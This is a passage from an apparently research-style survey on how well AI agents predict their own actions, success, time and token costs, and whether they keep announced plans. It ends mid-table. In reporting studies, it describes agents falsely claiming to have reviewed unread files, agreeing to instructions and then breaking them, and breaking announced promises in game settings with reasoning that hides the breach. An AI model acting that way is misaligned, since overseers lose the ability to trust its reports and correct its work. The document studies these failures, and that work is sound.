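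They also looked at an experiment by Lindsey, who inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and tested whether the model could detect it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B seemed to pass a version of this test. But the models also often reported an inserted thought when the prompt just told them they were obsessed with the concept. Even when given the option of naming the prompt as the cause, they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. The models may have detected something odd without being able to identify its source.

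*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) tested whether models can control their internal states when the text gives no clue about what to change. A model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, it received a score computed from its internal activity, with no explanation of the scoring. Across four models and three datasets, any control was small and inconsistent.

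Singh and colleagues think Binder and colleagues' findings are consistent with a model simulating its own answer, which meets the criterion of privileged access but not that of second-order computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable.

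An overseer can rely on an agent's forecast of its own next step without first settling these questions. If an agent forecasts that it will email the cheapest hall first, and such forecasts come true 97% of the time, the overseer can plan around it whether or not another model could have made the same forecast. Privileged access matters more when the overseer has no other way to check. But in the results so far, accuracy is often low, and an overseer can't plan around a forecast that is right half the time, even if it is only about a single word.

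### From one answer to a long run

The closest thing to a test of whether an agent can predict its own next step comes from work on making agents faster. If software can guess an agent's next tool call, it can run the call early so the agent doesn't have to wait. In *Speculate While You Reason*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, to predict their own next call partway through search and customer-service tasks. A prediction counted as correct only if the tool and every argument were right.

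| Who predicts the agent's next call | Qwen3-4B agent | Qwen3.5-4B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best smaller model from the same family | 18.6% | 22.3% |
| The agent itself, without extra training | 29.1% | 33.2% |
| The agent itself, after training | 61.2% | 66.3% |

The agents predicted their own actions better than the outsiders did, but this isn't evidence of privileged access, since the outsiders were smaller and hadn't trained on the agents' behaviour. Training may have made the agents more predictable as well as better at predicting. Binder and colleagues checked for this in their own experiment, but Ji and colleagues didn't. The scoring, though, is stricter than most overseers need. A search query that differs by one word counts as a miss, even though an overseer may only want to know whether the agent will search or send an email.

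These forecasts cover only the next call. If the better agent predicted each of five calls just before making it, and its errors were independent, it would get all five exactly right about 13% of the time. Predicting all five at the start would probably be harder. In the standard test, the model sees the exact prompt it will have to answer. An agent that is about to book a hall can't see the prompt it will face at its twelfth step, because that prompt will contain the manager's reply. Offering a deposit is the agent's own choice, but to predict that choice before it starts, the agent has to predict what the manager will say.

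An agent could instead describe its general tendencies, such as how often it gives way when someone pushes back. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether language models can do this, using nine evaluations that covered flattery, bias, lying under pressure, misuse of tools and other behaviour. They measured how often each model showed a behaviour in many different situations, then asked it to predict those rates. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pushback in each of many academic subjects. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject.

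The forecasts were scored by correlation across situations, which measures how well a model predicts where a behaviour is more common. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the forecasts don't help rank the situations.

| Information given | The model, about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (the same model, about AI agents in general) |
| Its measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same record) |
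| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (the same model, about AI agents in general) |

Models also predicted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own. When they could see the exact questions, their answers correlated 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. More information improved the predictions. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have learned a general picture of how AI assistants behave and that they describe this picture when asked about themselves.

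Similarity between the models doesn't explain this result. On two customer-service evaluations in which agents could break company policy, nearly all of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model, so each model had plenty to know about itself. Even when models saw the opening state of each task, their self-predictions correlated only 0.11 and 0.22 with their behaviour. Predictions about AI agents in general did worse (−0.09 and 0.02), but other models' forecasts of their own behaviour correlated 0.24 and 0.21 with the target model's behaviour, so the target's self-predictions were no better than theirs. Part of the difficulty may be that the opening state reveals little about how a long conversation will go.

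Blandfort and Pawar offer a plausible explanation for why their results differ from those of Binder and colleagues. When a model is about to answer a prompt, the computation that produces the answer also contains the answer's properties, and training can teach the model to report them. But no single computation contains how often the model gives way across hundreds of conversations. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models learned to predict some of it, but the training also changed how they behaved. The models' forecasts could therefore describe their behaviour before training. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour or question.

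The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all tested by Blandfort and Pawar. Stronger models had appeared by the end of 2026. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, these three frontier models described themselves barely more accurately than smaller models did (a difference in correlation of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17), though the interval allows for a modest improvement. None of the four evaluations was agentic, because several frontier models behaved almost identically across the agentic situations, which left little variation to predict.

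Asking models about themselves consistently made their forecasts more flattering. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on tests of ability. Dunning's volunteers erred in the same direction when they expected to buy more flowers for charity than their peers would.

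## Do agents know whether they will succeed and how long they will take?

An overseer usually cares more about whether an agent will finish the job than about which tool it will call next. Coding tasks are a good way to test forecasts of success because the outcome doesn't depend on how anyone responds to the agent. A fixed set of tests determines whether the code passes. The agent usually can't see the tests, so it has to guess what their writers counted as correct, but the writers made those choices beforehand. Results on coding tasks are therefore evidence about how well agents forecast their own performance, but not about how well they forecast outcomes that depend on other decision makers.

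### Overconfidence and costly contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and had them attempt the tasks separately. They warned the models in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Reasoning models had to make their forecasts without their usual hidden reasoning, since they could otherwise have solved the task first.

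Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In the second experiment, models could accept or decline contracts that paid $1 for working code and charged $1 for code that failed. Each model saw nine contracts in a row and could see its earlier results and profits. Half the tasks were ones that every model had solved in testing, and half were ones that every model had failed. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

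GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts and made roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began turning some down, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half and making a profit. It had mainly become more selective. Its forecasts had fallen only a little, and it was no better at telling the two kinds of task apart.

The earlier example of the ten halls shows how being pickier can raise profits without better forecasts. Cleo gives a 0.95 chance to the five halls where 80% accept and 0.65 to the five where 20% accept. If she bets $1 on every hall she thinks more likely than not to accept, she bets on all ten and breaks even. If she bets only when her forecast is at least 0.8, she bets on five, wins four and makes $3.

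Barkan and colleagues found that all the models made roughly the decisions a cautious bettor would make given their stated probabilities. This suggests that those probabilities reflect something the models act on, and that the models lost money more through bad forecasts than through bad decisions. Even after seeing themselves fail about half the time, all the models still expected to succeed more often than not.

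In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source projects, and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. Most models' estimates didn't improve as they worked on each task, though the researchers had expected them to. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. Their discrimination improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

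### Asking before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder tasks, which needed an average of 107 lines of changes across about four files. A separate agent made the forecasts, using the same model as the agent that did the work. The forecaster could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast before the work | Average estimate after seeing the result | Average estimate after looking for bugs |
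|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The often-quoted gap between 77% and 22% is therefore between Gemini's success rate and its assessment of finished work. Its forecasts before the work were even further from its success rate.

An overseer with a record of past results could do better than any of these forecasters. GPT-5.2-Codex solves 35% of such tasks, and predicting a 35% chance of success every time would give a Brier score of 0.23. The forecasts made before the work scored 0.33. For Claude the two scores are 0.20 and 0.34, and for Gemini they are 0.17 and 0.77.

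Seeing the finished work didn't help the forecasters tell successes from failures. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work and 0.58 after it, Claude's fell from 0.64 to 0.55, and Gemini's was close to chance both times. With 100 tasks, these differences could be luck, but all three are in the same direction. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewer more confident. In one case, the forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent might get the exact name of a browser setting wrong. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

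Confidence mostly fell during the work. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate. An overseer could not have used the drop to spot failing tasks, because it was slightly larger on tasks that Claude solved than on tasks that it failed. Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, saw confidence rise in Claude models. The studies used different models and tasks, but it may also matter that Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about itself, while this study asked an outsider to look at a half-finished job, which looks incomplete whether or not it is going well.

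Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, made its estimates better calibrated. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and observed success, fell from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT. Ordinary reviewers mostly noted what was good about a patch and rarely tried to prove it wrong. For example, one failed patch was a one-line change that added a field to a library catalogue's search. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because it followed the data further and saw that a later function would drop the field.

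But a reviewer can also improve its calibration by lowering all its estimates, as GPT seems to have done. Its estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that failed. Rescaling its ordinary estimates to fit the known results would have reduced the error much further, to 0.01. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on patches that worked and 16 on those that failed, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. Those reviewers may have found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

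### Training and outside control

Training can improve an agent's predictions of its own success more than changing the prompt can. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), Hathidara had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, play a text game about household chores and state at every step how likely it was to finish the chore. The model attempted each chore six times. Hathidara then trained it by scoring each stated probability against the outcome of that attempt, using the Brier score plus a term that discouraged extreme answers. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model completed as many chores as before.

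The model mainly learned to recognise which chores it would fail, which it could do from its first step. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same chore. This helps an overseer decide whether to hand over a job, but is less useful for deciding halfway through whether to stop.

Models that know how well they do in individual subjects may still misjudge their chances on tasks that combine two. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models on 112 questions that each combined two of eight subject areas. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none got more than 54% right. Wang also measured how much larger the gap between forecast and result was on a mixed question than in its main subject alone. The models' values ranged from 0.43 to 0.76, where 0 would mean that mixing made no difference.

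One possible reason is that models don't multiply the probabilities of success for each skill a question needs. A model that is right 70% of the time at each of two independent skills should be right 49% of the time on a question that needs both, but it may report a confidence close to 70%.

Wang also tested whether models act on what they know about themselves. The models worked on two-part tasks, and for each part they could answer, use a tool or hand it over. Wang counted a confident failure when a model handled a part in one of its weak subjects alone and got it wrong.

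| What the model had to go on | Confident failures, as a share of weak-subject parts |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.600 |
| Its own past scores by subject | 0.605 |
| Its scores and instructions for using them | 0.514 |
| No choice: an outside program handed over parts in weak subjects | 0.143 |

Part of the last drop in confident failures follows from how the measure is defined, because a model can't fail at a task it doesn't get to attempt. The drop also doesn't show whether the work got done. In the cases that Wang checked, whoever took over was right only about half the time. With help of that quality, the share of tasks completed correctly would rise from 37% to 48%, a much smaller gain than the fall in confident failures suggests. About 39% of the handovers were unnecessary, since the model would have succeeded by itself.

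Oddly, seeing their own scores made no difference to the models, although Sonnet 3.5 had become more selective about contracts after seeing its own failures. Perhaps a model learns more from a string of recent losses than from a table of averages. The two studies also tested different models, and the only leading commercial model in Wang's set was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old.

In one test, newer models judged their finished work fairly well. Agents in *CodeActionBench* (2026) controlled a robot by writing code and had to say at the end whether the task was complete. GPT-6 Astra reported success in 98% of the attempts that had succeeded, and its final verdicts were correct more often than Claude Opus 5's, including when the robot had failed. But robots give fairly direct feedback, and the agents weren't making forecasts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026)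 found that agents often leave requested work undone and commonly give a misleading account of it, possibly because training rewards work that looks finished.

### How long a task will take

Newer models have also forecast how long they will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) collected 222 tasks from 18 existing tests, ranging from exam questions to building software and running research. It asked three agents how many minutes each task would take, then timed separate runs with no time limit.

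| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Average overestimate | Typical miss, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | about 3 times | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |

The last two columns differ because errors in opposite directions cancel out when averaged. If an agent forecasts 30 minutes for a 10-minute task and 10 minutes for a 30-minute task, it has no overall bias but misses by a factor of three both times. Astra and Fable are only mildly biased, but their forecasts for individual tasks are poor.

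These agents finished sooner than they had forecast on most tasks, which is the opposite of the human planning fallacy. Stopping early doesn't necessarily mean that an agent succeeded.

In the researchers' preliminary experiments, agents forecast how long they would take to rebuild a program from scratch, then rebuilt it. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. These averages are misleading because both agents gave nearly the same forecast for every program, about an hour and a half, and Opus happened to work at a pace close to its forecast. When the true time doubled, Opus's forecast rose by only about 18% and GPT-5.5's by about 14%.

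In later preliminary experiments on a wider range of tasks, Fable 5 overestimated its time by a factor of 3.1 on successful runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 9.9. Sol's figure is much lower than in the earlier experiments, perhaps partly because the earlier set contained more short exam questions and the later calculation left out unsuccessful runs. In the later experiments, all three agents' forecasts also rose roughly in proportion to the true times, so the agents had some idea of which tasks were long.

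Agents also graded their own rebuilt programs. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20% on average, and Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several programs that scored below 50. Opus 5 usually underrated its work, often by more than ten points. But when their attempts to rebuild the programming language PHP failed, both Opus 5 and Sol guessed about 70, and the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

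Astra is poor at predicting how long a task needs, but it can make a prediction like "I will work on this for an hour" come true. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the agents how long to work, Astra stopped within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, and Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable about twice as long. The extra time often achieved little. Astra's score was the same on the longest and shortest requests for 64% of tasks, and in 14 of the 158 runs whose records the researchers could classify, it seemed to finish and then slept.

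Agents cannot sense time passing, and they rely heavily on timestamps even to judge how long a finished run took. When Sol could see the full record of a finished run, its estimate of the duration was typically off by 7%. After the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues, its estimate was off by a factor of more than five.

Records from the AI Village, the project whose agents organised the San Francisco event, show something similar. Agents there tracked their working time accurately when they could see timestamps. But when they chose to wait, the typical gap between estimated and actual time more than doubled, across 6,070 logged pauses. They also copied each other's time claims. After 74 minutes of work, one agent claimed more than 80, a second confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third repeated it.

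### Budgets point the other way

Studies of computing budgets have found the opposite bias. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed the records of agents' runs and, after every turn, asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible. They tested five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, web-style research questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it.

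The models were also late to predict failure. In failed runs, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their warnings were still useful, because stopping each run when the model first rated success as impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Agents that completed more tasks were only slightly better at these estimates.

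In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues asked eight models to inspect a software task and forecast their token use before starting. All eight underestimated it, and the correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39. Two of the older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task.

Some of this error is unavoidable because cost and token use can vary between runs of the same task, so no single prediction can be right for every run. When one agent repeated the same task four times, its most expensive run cost about twice as much as its cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

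Agents underestimated their tokens and overestimated their minutes, perhaps only because the studies used different models and tasks. But the same agent could also make both errors. If it expects to use half as many tokens as it really will and thinks it works at a fifth of its true speed, its forecast in minutes will be 2.5 times too high.

This is plausible, because most of what a model has read about how long work takes describes people, who are much slower. In preliminary tests, Fable 5 and Sol expected a skilled professional to take three to four times longer than they would, but they may not have adjusted enough. Tokens are also easy to undercount, because the model rereads the whole record of its work at every turn, so the total grows much faster than the amount it writes.

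### From one step to a whole task

The results rule out one simple version of the claim that agents can forecast outcomes they control. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the coding agents' success didn't depend on any other person's decision, yet their forecasts before the work were too high by 35 percentage points or more. The students who forecast when they would finish their coursework were about as overconfident.

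But an agent could be nearly right about every step of a task and still be badly wrong about the whole task. Suppose a repair takes 50 steps, each equally likely to work, and any failure ruins it. An agent that completes 35% of such repairs gets each step right with probability 0.979. If it believes the probability is 0.993, it will forecast a 70% chance of success. The 35% and 70% are GPT-5.2-Codex's actual success rate and average forecast, and in this example the error on each step is only 1.4 percentage points. Real agents can notice and fix mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide to how small errors build up.

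When a booking agent says it will fill in a form, it is predicting something much more like one of those 50 steps than the whole repair. These studies don't separately score predictions about single steps. They give an overseer good reason to distrust an agent's confidence about a long job, even one it can do alone, but little reason to doubt that it can fill in the form.

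## Do agents carry out the plans they announce?

An agent may say it will fill in a form and then not do it, even though it can. Perhaps nothing committed it to its plan, or it forgot what it intended to do. It may also have learned something that made another step better, or gained by breaking its word. Each time, the overseer sees that the agent didn't take the step it announced, but only some of these cases are faults.

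When an agent announces a plan, it predicts its own actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes three records of an agent's session: the plan it states, the log of its tool calls and its final report to the user. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software records the log, so researchers can check the plan and the report against the log.

### Plans that nothing enforces

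Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared plans with logs for agents built on DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The agents did household chores in a text game, used websites (in two tests, Mind2Web and WebArena) and repaired software. Before each task, the agent chose one of four kinds of plan and wrote it out:

- **Predefined:** a fixed list of steps.
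- **Sequential:** a list that the agent can revise after each step.
- **Hierarchical:** a goal broken into subgoals, each with its own steps.
- **Search:** several alternative routes to the goal.

The agent then worked with the plan in its prompt, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one, as most agents do. A program picked out the steps of the plan that described actions and looked for them in the log. A run counted as following the plan only if all of these steps appeared in the log in the announced order. Extra actions in between were allowed, and an action counted even if it achieved nothing.

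By this test, agents kept to their plans in 42–68% of runs on WebArena, depending on the model, and in 12–45% on the other three tests. The kind of plan mattered too:

| Kind of plan | Household chores | Mind2Web | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 31–49% | 51–70% | 21–23% |
| Predefined | too few plans | 15–29% | 28–30% |
| Hierarchical | 1–11% | 15–23% | 15–17% |

Agents rarely chose search plans. On Mind2Web, Gemma chose enough of them to measure how often it carried them out, and it followed about 1% of them. But the routes in a search plan are alternatives, so an agent that succeeds by one route has good reason to skip the rest.

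Hierarchical plans were also longer, averaging 6 to 11 steps compared with 3 to 5 for sequential ones, which may explain much of the difference. On household chores, agents kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Small chances of going off plan at each step add up, as in the earlier example of the 50-step repair, but they explain only part of the drop. If the chance of keeping to each step were constant, then based on the shorter plans, DeepSeek would keep to about 24% of plans with six or seven steps, Qwen to 23% and Gemma to 36%. DeepSeek came close at 21%, but Qwen kept to only 10% and Gemma to 5%.

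These percentages are rough, because it is often unclear whether an agent has kept to its plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on 71, only modestly better than chance (κ = 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The program's judgments matched each person's about as well as the two people's matched each other.

Having a plan in the prompt made little difference to success. In all 12 combinations of model and test, agents with a plan came within five percentage points of agents without one. Oota and colleagues then wrote separate software for each kind of plan, which took the agent through the plan's structure instead of leaving it to choose freely. These are DeepSeek's success rates:

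| Test | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Agent's chosen kind of plan, enforced | Best single kind of plan, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% |
| Software repairs | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% |

Across the three models, enforcing the kind of plan the agent had chosen beat putting the plan in the prompt in 10 of the 12 combinations. The much larger gain on household chores, from 48% to 92%, came from using search plans for every task, whatever the agent would have chosen. The search software tries up to four routes, each from a fresh copy of the game, and keeps the most promising result. The extra attempts don't account for all of the gain, since search beat the best of three ordinary attempts by 12 to 38 points on this test. But this kind of search requires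 a task that can be restarted, and a booking agent can't start again with a manager who has already received its first email.

Even when a plan was enforced, agents didn't always finish it, because each run had a limited number of actions. With predefined plans, agents completed every step in 54–73% of household runs but only about 1% of software repairs.

### Plans built on guesses

Some departures from a plan are sensible. One household plan gave two routes for finding a tomato, one starting at the fridge and the other at the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took a tomato from there, so it didn't need to finish the fridge route. Oota and colleagues also had a language model grade how fully agents followed their plans, and told it not to penalise valid revisions that the agent had made explicit. The program that checked the order of steps had no such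 exception, so its figures count sensible departures along with careless ones.

How often an agent has to change its plan depends partly on how much of the plan is guesswork. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared two approaches to planning with missing information. In one task, an agent had to reach a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connected. In another, it had to move an object between rooms in a five-room house. Conservative agents planned only from facts they were given or had observed, so they often planned no further than the next unexplored room. Aggressive agents guessed every missing fact, planned all the way to the goal and replanned when an action failed.

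The two approaches solved similar shares of the problems, but conservative agents usually had far fewer failed attempts. Aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer calls to the model when they had accurate statistics about the building (for example, that one room lay west of another 83% of the time). Without the statistics, they saved few calls. Conservative agents never received the statistics, so some of the 40% reduction may come from the extra information rather than from planning further ahead.

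The models treated these statistics almost as certainties. If a route depends on four connections, and each independently has an 83% chance of existing, the whole route exists only 47% of the time. An agent that says it will take this route is overconfident about its own future steps because it is overconfident about the building. A booking agent makes the same mistake if it says it will pay the deposit on Tuesday without knowing whether the manager will have replied by then.

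Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning in familiar settings where mistakes do little harm, and conservative planning in unfamiliar settings where the stakes are high. An agent could also plan all the way to the goal but tell its overseer which steps are based on guesses, so that the overseer knows which parts of the plan are likely to change.

### Intentions that get lost

An agent can also fail to act because the right moment comes hours or days after it formed the intention. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) ran eight models through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent chose an everyday activity and decided whether any intended task was now due, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment once a slot opened.

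In the most successful of eight set-ups, the models carried out an average of 50% of tasks that came up on one day and fell due on another. The highest average for tasks that had changed since the agent first heard of them was 47%. GPT-5.4 scored 79% overall on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken actions, compared with an average of 65% for the eight models in the same set-up.

Keeping a to-do list reduced mistaken actions from 199 to 134 across the eight models, but didn't help with tasks due on a later day. Automatic prompts every 30 simulated minutes to consider checking for changes raised success on changed tasks from 38% to 47%, but mistaken actions rose to 489. In Koehler and Poon's survey experiment, a well-timed reminder led more people to take part. Frequent prompting seems to be less precise for agents, which may respond by doing things that aren't due.

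An agent can fail to act on an intention even when the text stating it is still available. In *TriggerBench* (2026), models working with 100,000 tokens of text could nearly always retrieve the relevant information when asked, but were much worse at acting on it unprompted. The text stating an intention may also be lost if software shortens a long conversation to save space. Liu and Gabriel didn't test whether agents lose intentions this way.

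The end of a session is a more predictable danger, and the agent can prepare for it by saving a note or scheduling the task. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers promises that no available tool could keep, but it also reports tests in which models had tools for reminders and memory. Four small models failed to call the scheduling tool for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, and the memory tool for 8.6% of the promises that needed that one. GPT-6.1 Sol failed to call the scheduling tool for 1.2%, though it judged its own replies. When an agent says "I'll remind you at nine" and sets no reminder, an overseer can spot the problem immediately by checking for the tool call.

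### Shortcuts and broken promises

In other cases the agent breaks an instruction it has just accepted and has had little chance to forget. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, asked six models to check 50 files by opening each one individually, but also gave them a tool that read many files at once. When the request had no added emphasis, the models used that tool instead in all 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction and then broke it in all ten of its sessions.

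The models were often able to comply. Removing the shortcut raised compliance to 75%, and a single correction fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. The prompt's wording also affected compliance. When it explicitly forbade reading the files in a batch, Claude Sonnet 4 always complied and GPT-4o never did.

Shin argues that such failures are inevitable when training rewards models for what they write but not for what they do. That seems too strong, since a change of wording could take the same model from never complying to always complying. A tempting shortcut doesn't explain every failure either, because models also failed at a task with no batch tool. They were supposed to find and mask personal data before analysing it, and they complied in only 4% of sessions. These models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

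*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models would break promises for gain in six one-round games. Each model read that it had publicly announced a move, learned what the other players had announced, and then chose its real move in private. Models chose a different move from the one announced in 57% of cases. They took 73% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group and 38% of the opportunities to gain at the group's expense.

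The researchers assigned these promises to the models, told each model to maximise its own payout, and set no penalty for breaking a promise. The 57% is therefore weak evidence about how often agents break promises they make to users. It does show that a public announcement does little to restrain a model whose instructions conflict with it. In most of the models, the reasoning behind most broken promises didn't acknowledge breaking one, so an overseer who searched that reasoning for signs of deceit would miss many of them.

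Whether a departure from an announced plan is harmless can depend on what the other players do. In one game, a volunteer gets nothing, everyone else gets $1 if at least one player volunteers, and each player loses $5 if nobody does. Suppose three players have all announced that they will volunteer. Any one of them can drop out and gain $1 without hurting the others, as long as somebody else still volunteers. If all three drop out for this reason, each loses $5. Shi and colleagues classify each departure assuming that the other players do what they announced, so they would count all three departures as harmless.

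### When is changing the plan a fault?

When an overseer has asked only for a result, the agent should usually be free to change how it gets there. If it said it would ring the largest hall first and then reads that the hall is closed for repairs, it should ring another hall rather than keep to the plan. Liu and Gabriel's test applies the same principle by counting it as an error to carry out a task that the user has cancelled.

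An agent has less freedom to change how it does a task when the method is part of the request. If an auditor asks it to open every file and it reads a summary instead, it hasn't done what the auditor asked, even if its conclusions are right. If the agent thinks the method is wasteful, it can say so before it starts.

Other people may also rely on the agent's plan. Suppose the agent says it will ring a hall before noon, so a colleague doesn't. If the agent then finds a better hall, it may be right to change its plan, but it would be wrong not to tell the colleague. If it tells them at eleven, they still have time to ring the first hall themselves, but by five it is too late. If the agent promised to ring, announcing a change doesn't release it from the promise. Only the person it made the promise to can do that.

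If an agent admits that it left work unfinished, its overseer can do something about it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports how often agents admit this. Agents built on 12 models had to review sets of files that were small enough to read in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, they left at least one file entirely unread. They admitted the gap in 20% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention it in 27%, and falsely claimed to have reviewed everything in 53%. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, so these rates may not hold for ordinary work.

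The agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77% of the defects the researchers had planted, while those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%. But the honest agents' overseers knew to ask someone to read the remaining files, whereas overseers who received a false claim had no reason to look again.

An overseer can't reliably detect false claims by reading the agent's report more carefully. Shin gave nine people the written output, but not the logs, from a set of sessions. The model had followed the instructions in 15 of those sessions, but the majority failed to recognise that in any of them. Checking the log therefore also benefits an agent that has done what it promised.

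## How much accuracy is lost when the others' actions are unknown?

The studies so far mostly cover what agents do themselves. Ni and colleagues tested how much harder forecasting becomes when other people's actions are unknown. They had language models forecast the same events twice. In one version, the models received everyone's actions and only had to predict the result. In the other, they received the actions of only one participant, called the "agent" in the study, and also had to predict what everyone else would do.

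### A board game and a betting market

Half of the events came from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. Players write their orders privately and reveal them together, and the game involves no chance (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *No Press Diplomacy*). Suppose France orders its army in Paris into Burgundy, with support from its army in Marseille. If a German army tries to enter Burgundy at the same time, France wins. But if Italy also attacks Marseille, the support fails, France and Germany are equally strong, and neither gets in. Anyone who knew all the orders could work out the next board exactly, but a player who knows only France's orders can't.

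The other half came from Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. A share's price, between 0 and 1, is interpreted as the chance that the event will happen. The models forecast whether the price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. The records show completed trades but not the waiting offers that filled them, so the next price is uncertain even to someone who knows every order.

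Ni and colleagues started with 33,279 human games of Diplomacy played without negotiation, and kept the 99.7% that a program with the game's rules could reproduce exactly. They also used 79 million Polymarket orders from 4,176 markets. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, on 20,000 examples from each source, half with everyone's actions and half with only the agent's. They prompted GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol without training them. The main tests used 1,000 Diplomacy phases (a phase is one round of orders) and 1,333 market hours.

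The main measure for Diplomacy was exact match, which counts a forecast as correct only if it gets every player's units and supply centres right. The researchers reported separate results for movement phases, in which the players' orders interact as they do in the Burgundy example. In the other phases, players withdraw beaten units or add and remove units, and one player's order rarely affects another's.

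| Correct forecasts | Diplomacy, everyone's actions | Diplomacy, own only | Movement phases, everyone's actions | Movement phases, own only | Polymarket, everyone's actions | Polymarket, own only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (trained) | 65.1% | 20.8% | 30.8% | 1.8% | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (trained) | 59.7% | 20.1% | 23.6% | 1.6% | 66.1% | 59.9% |
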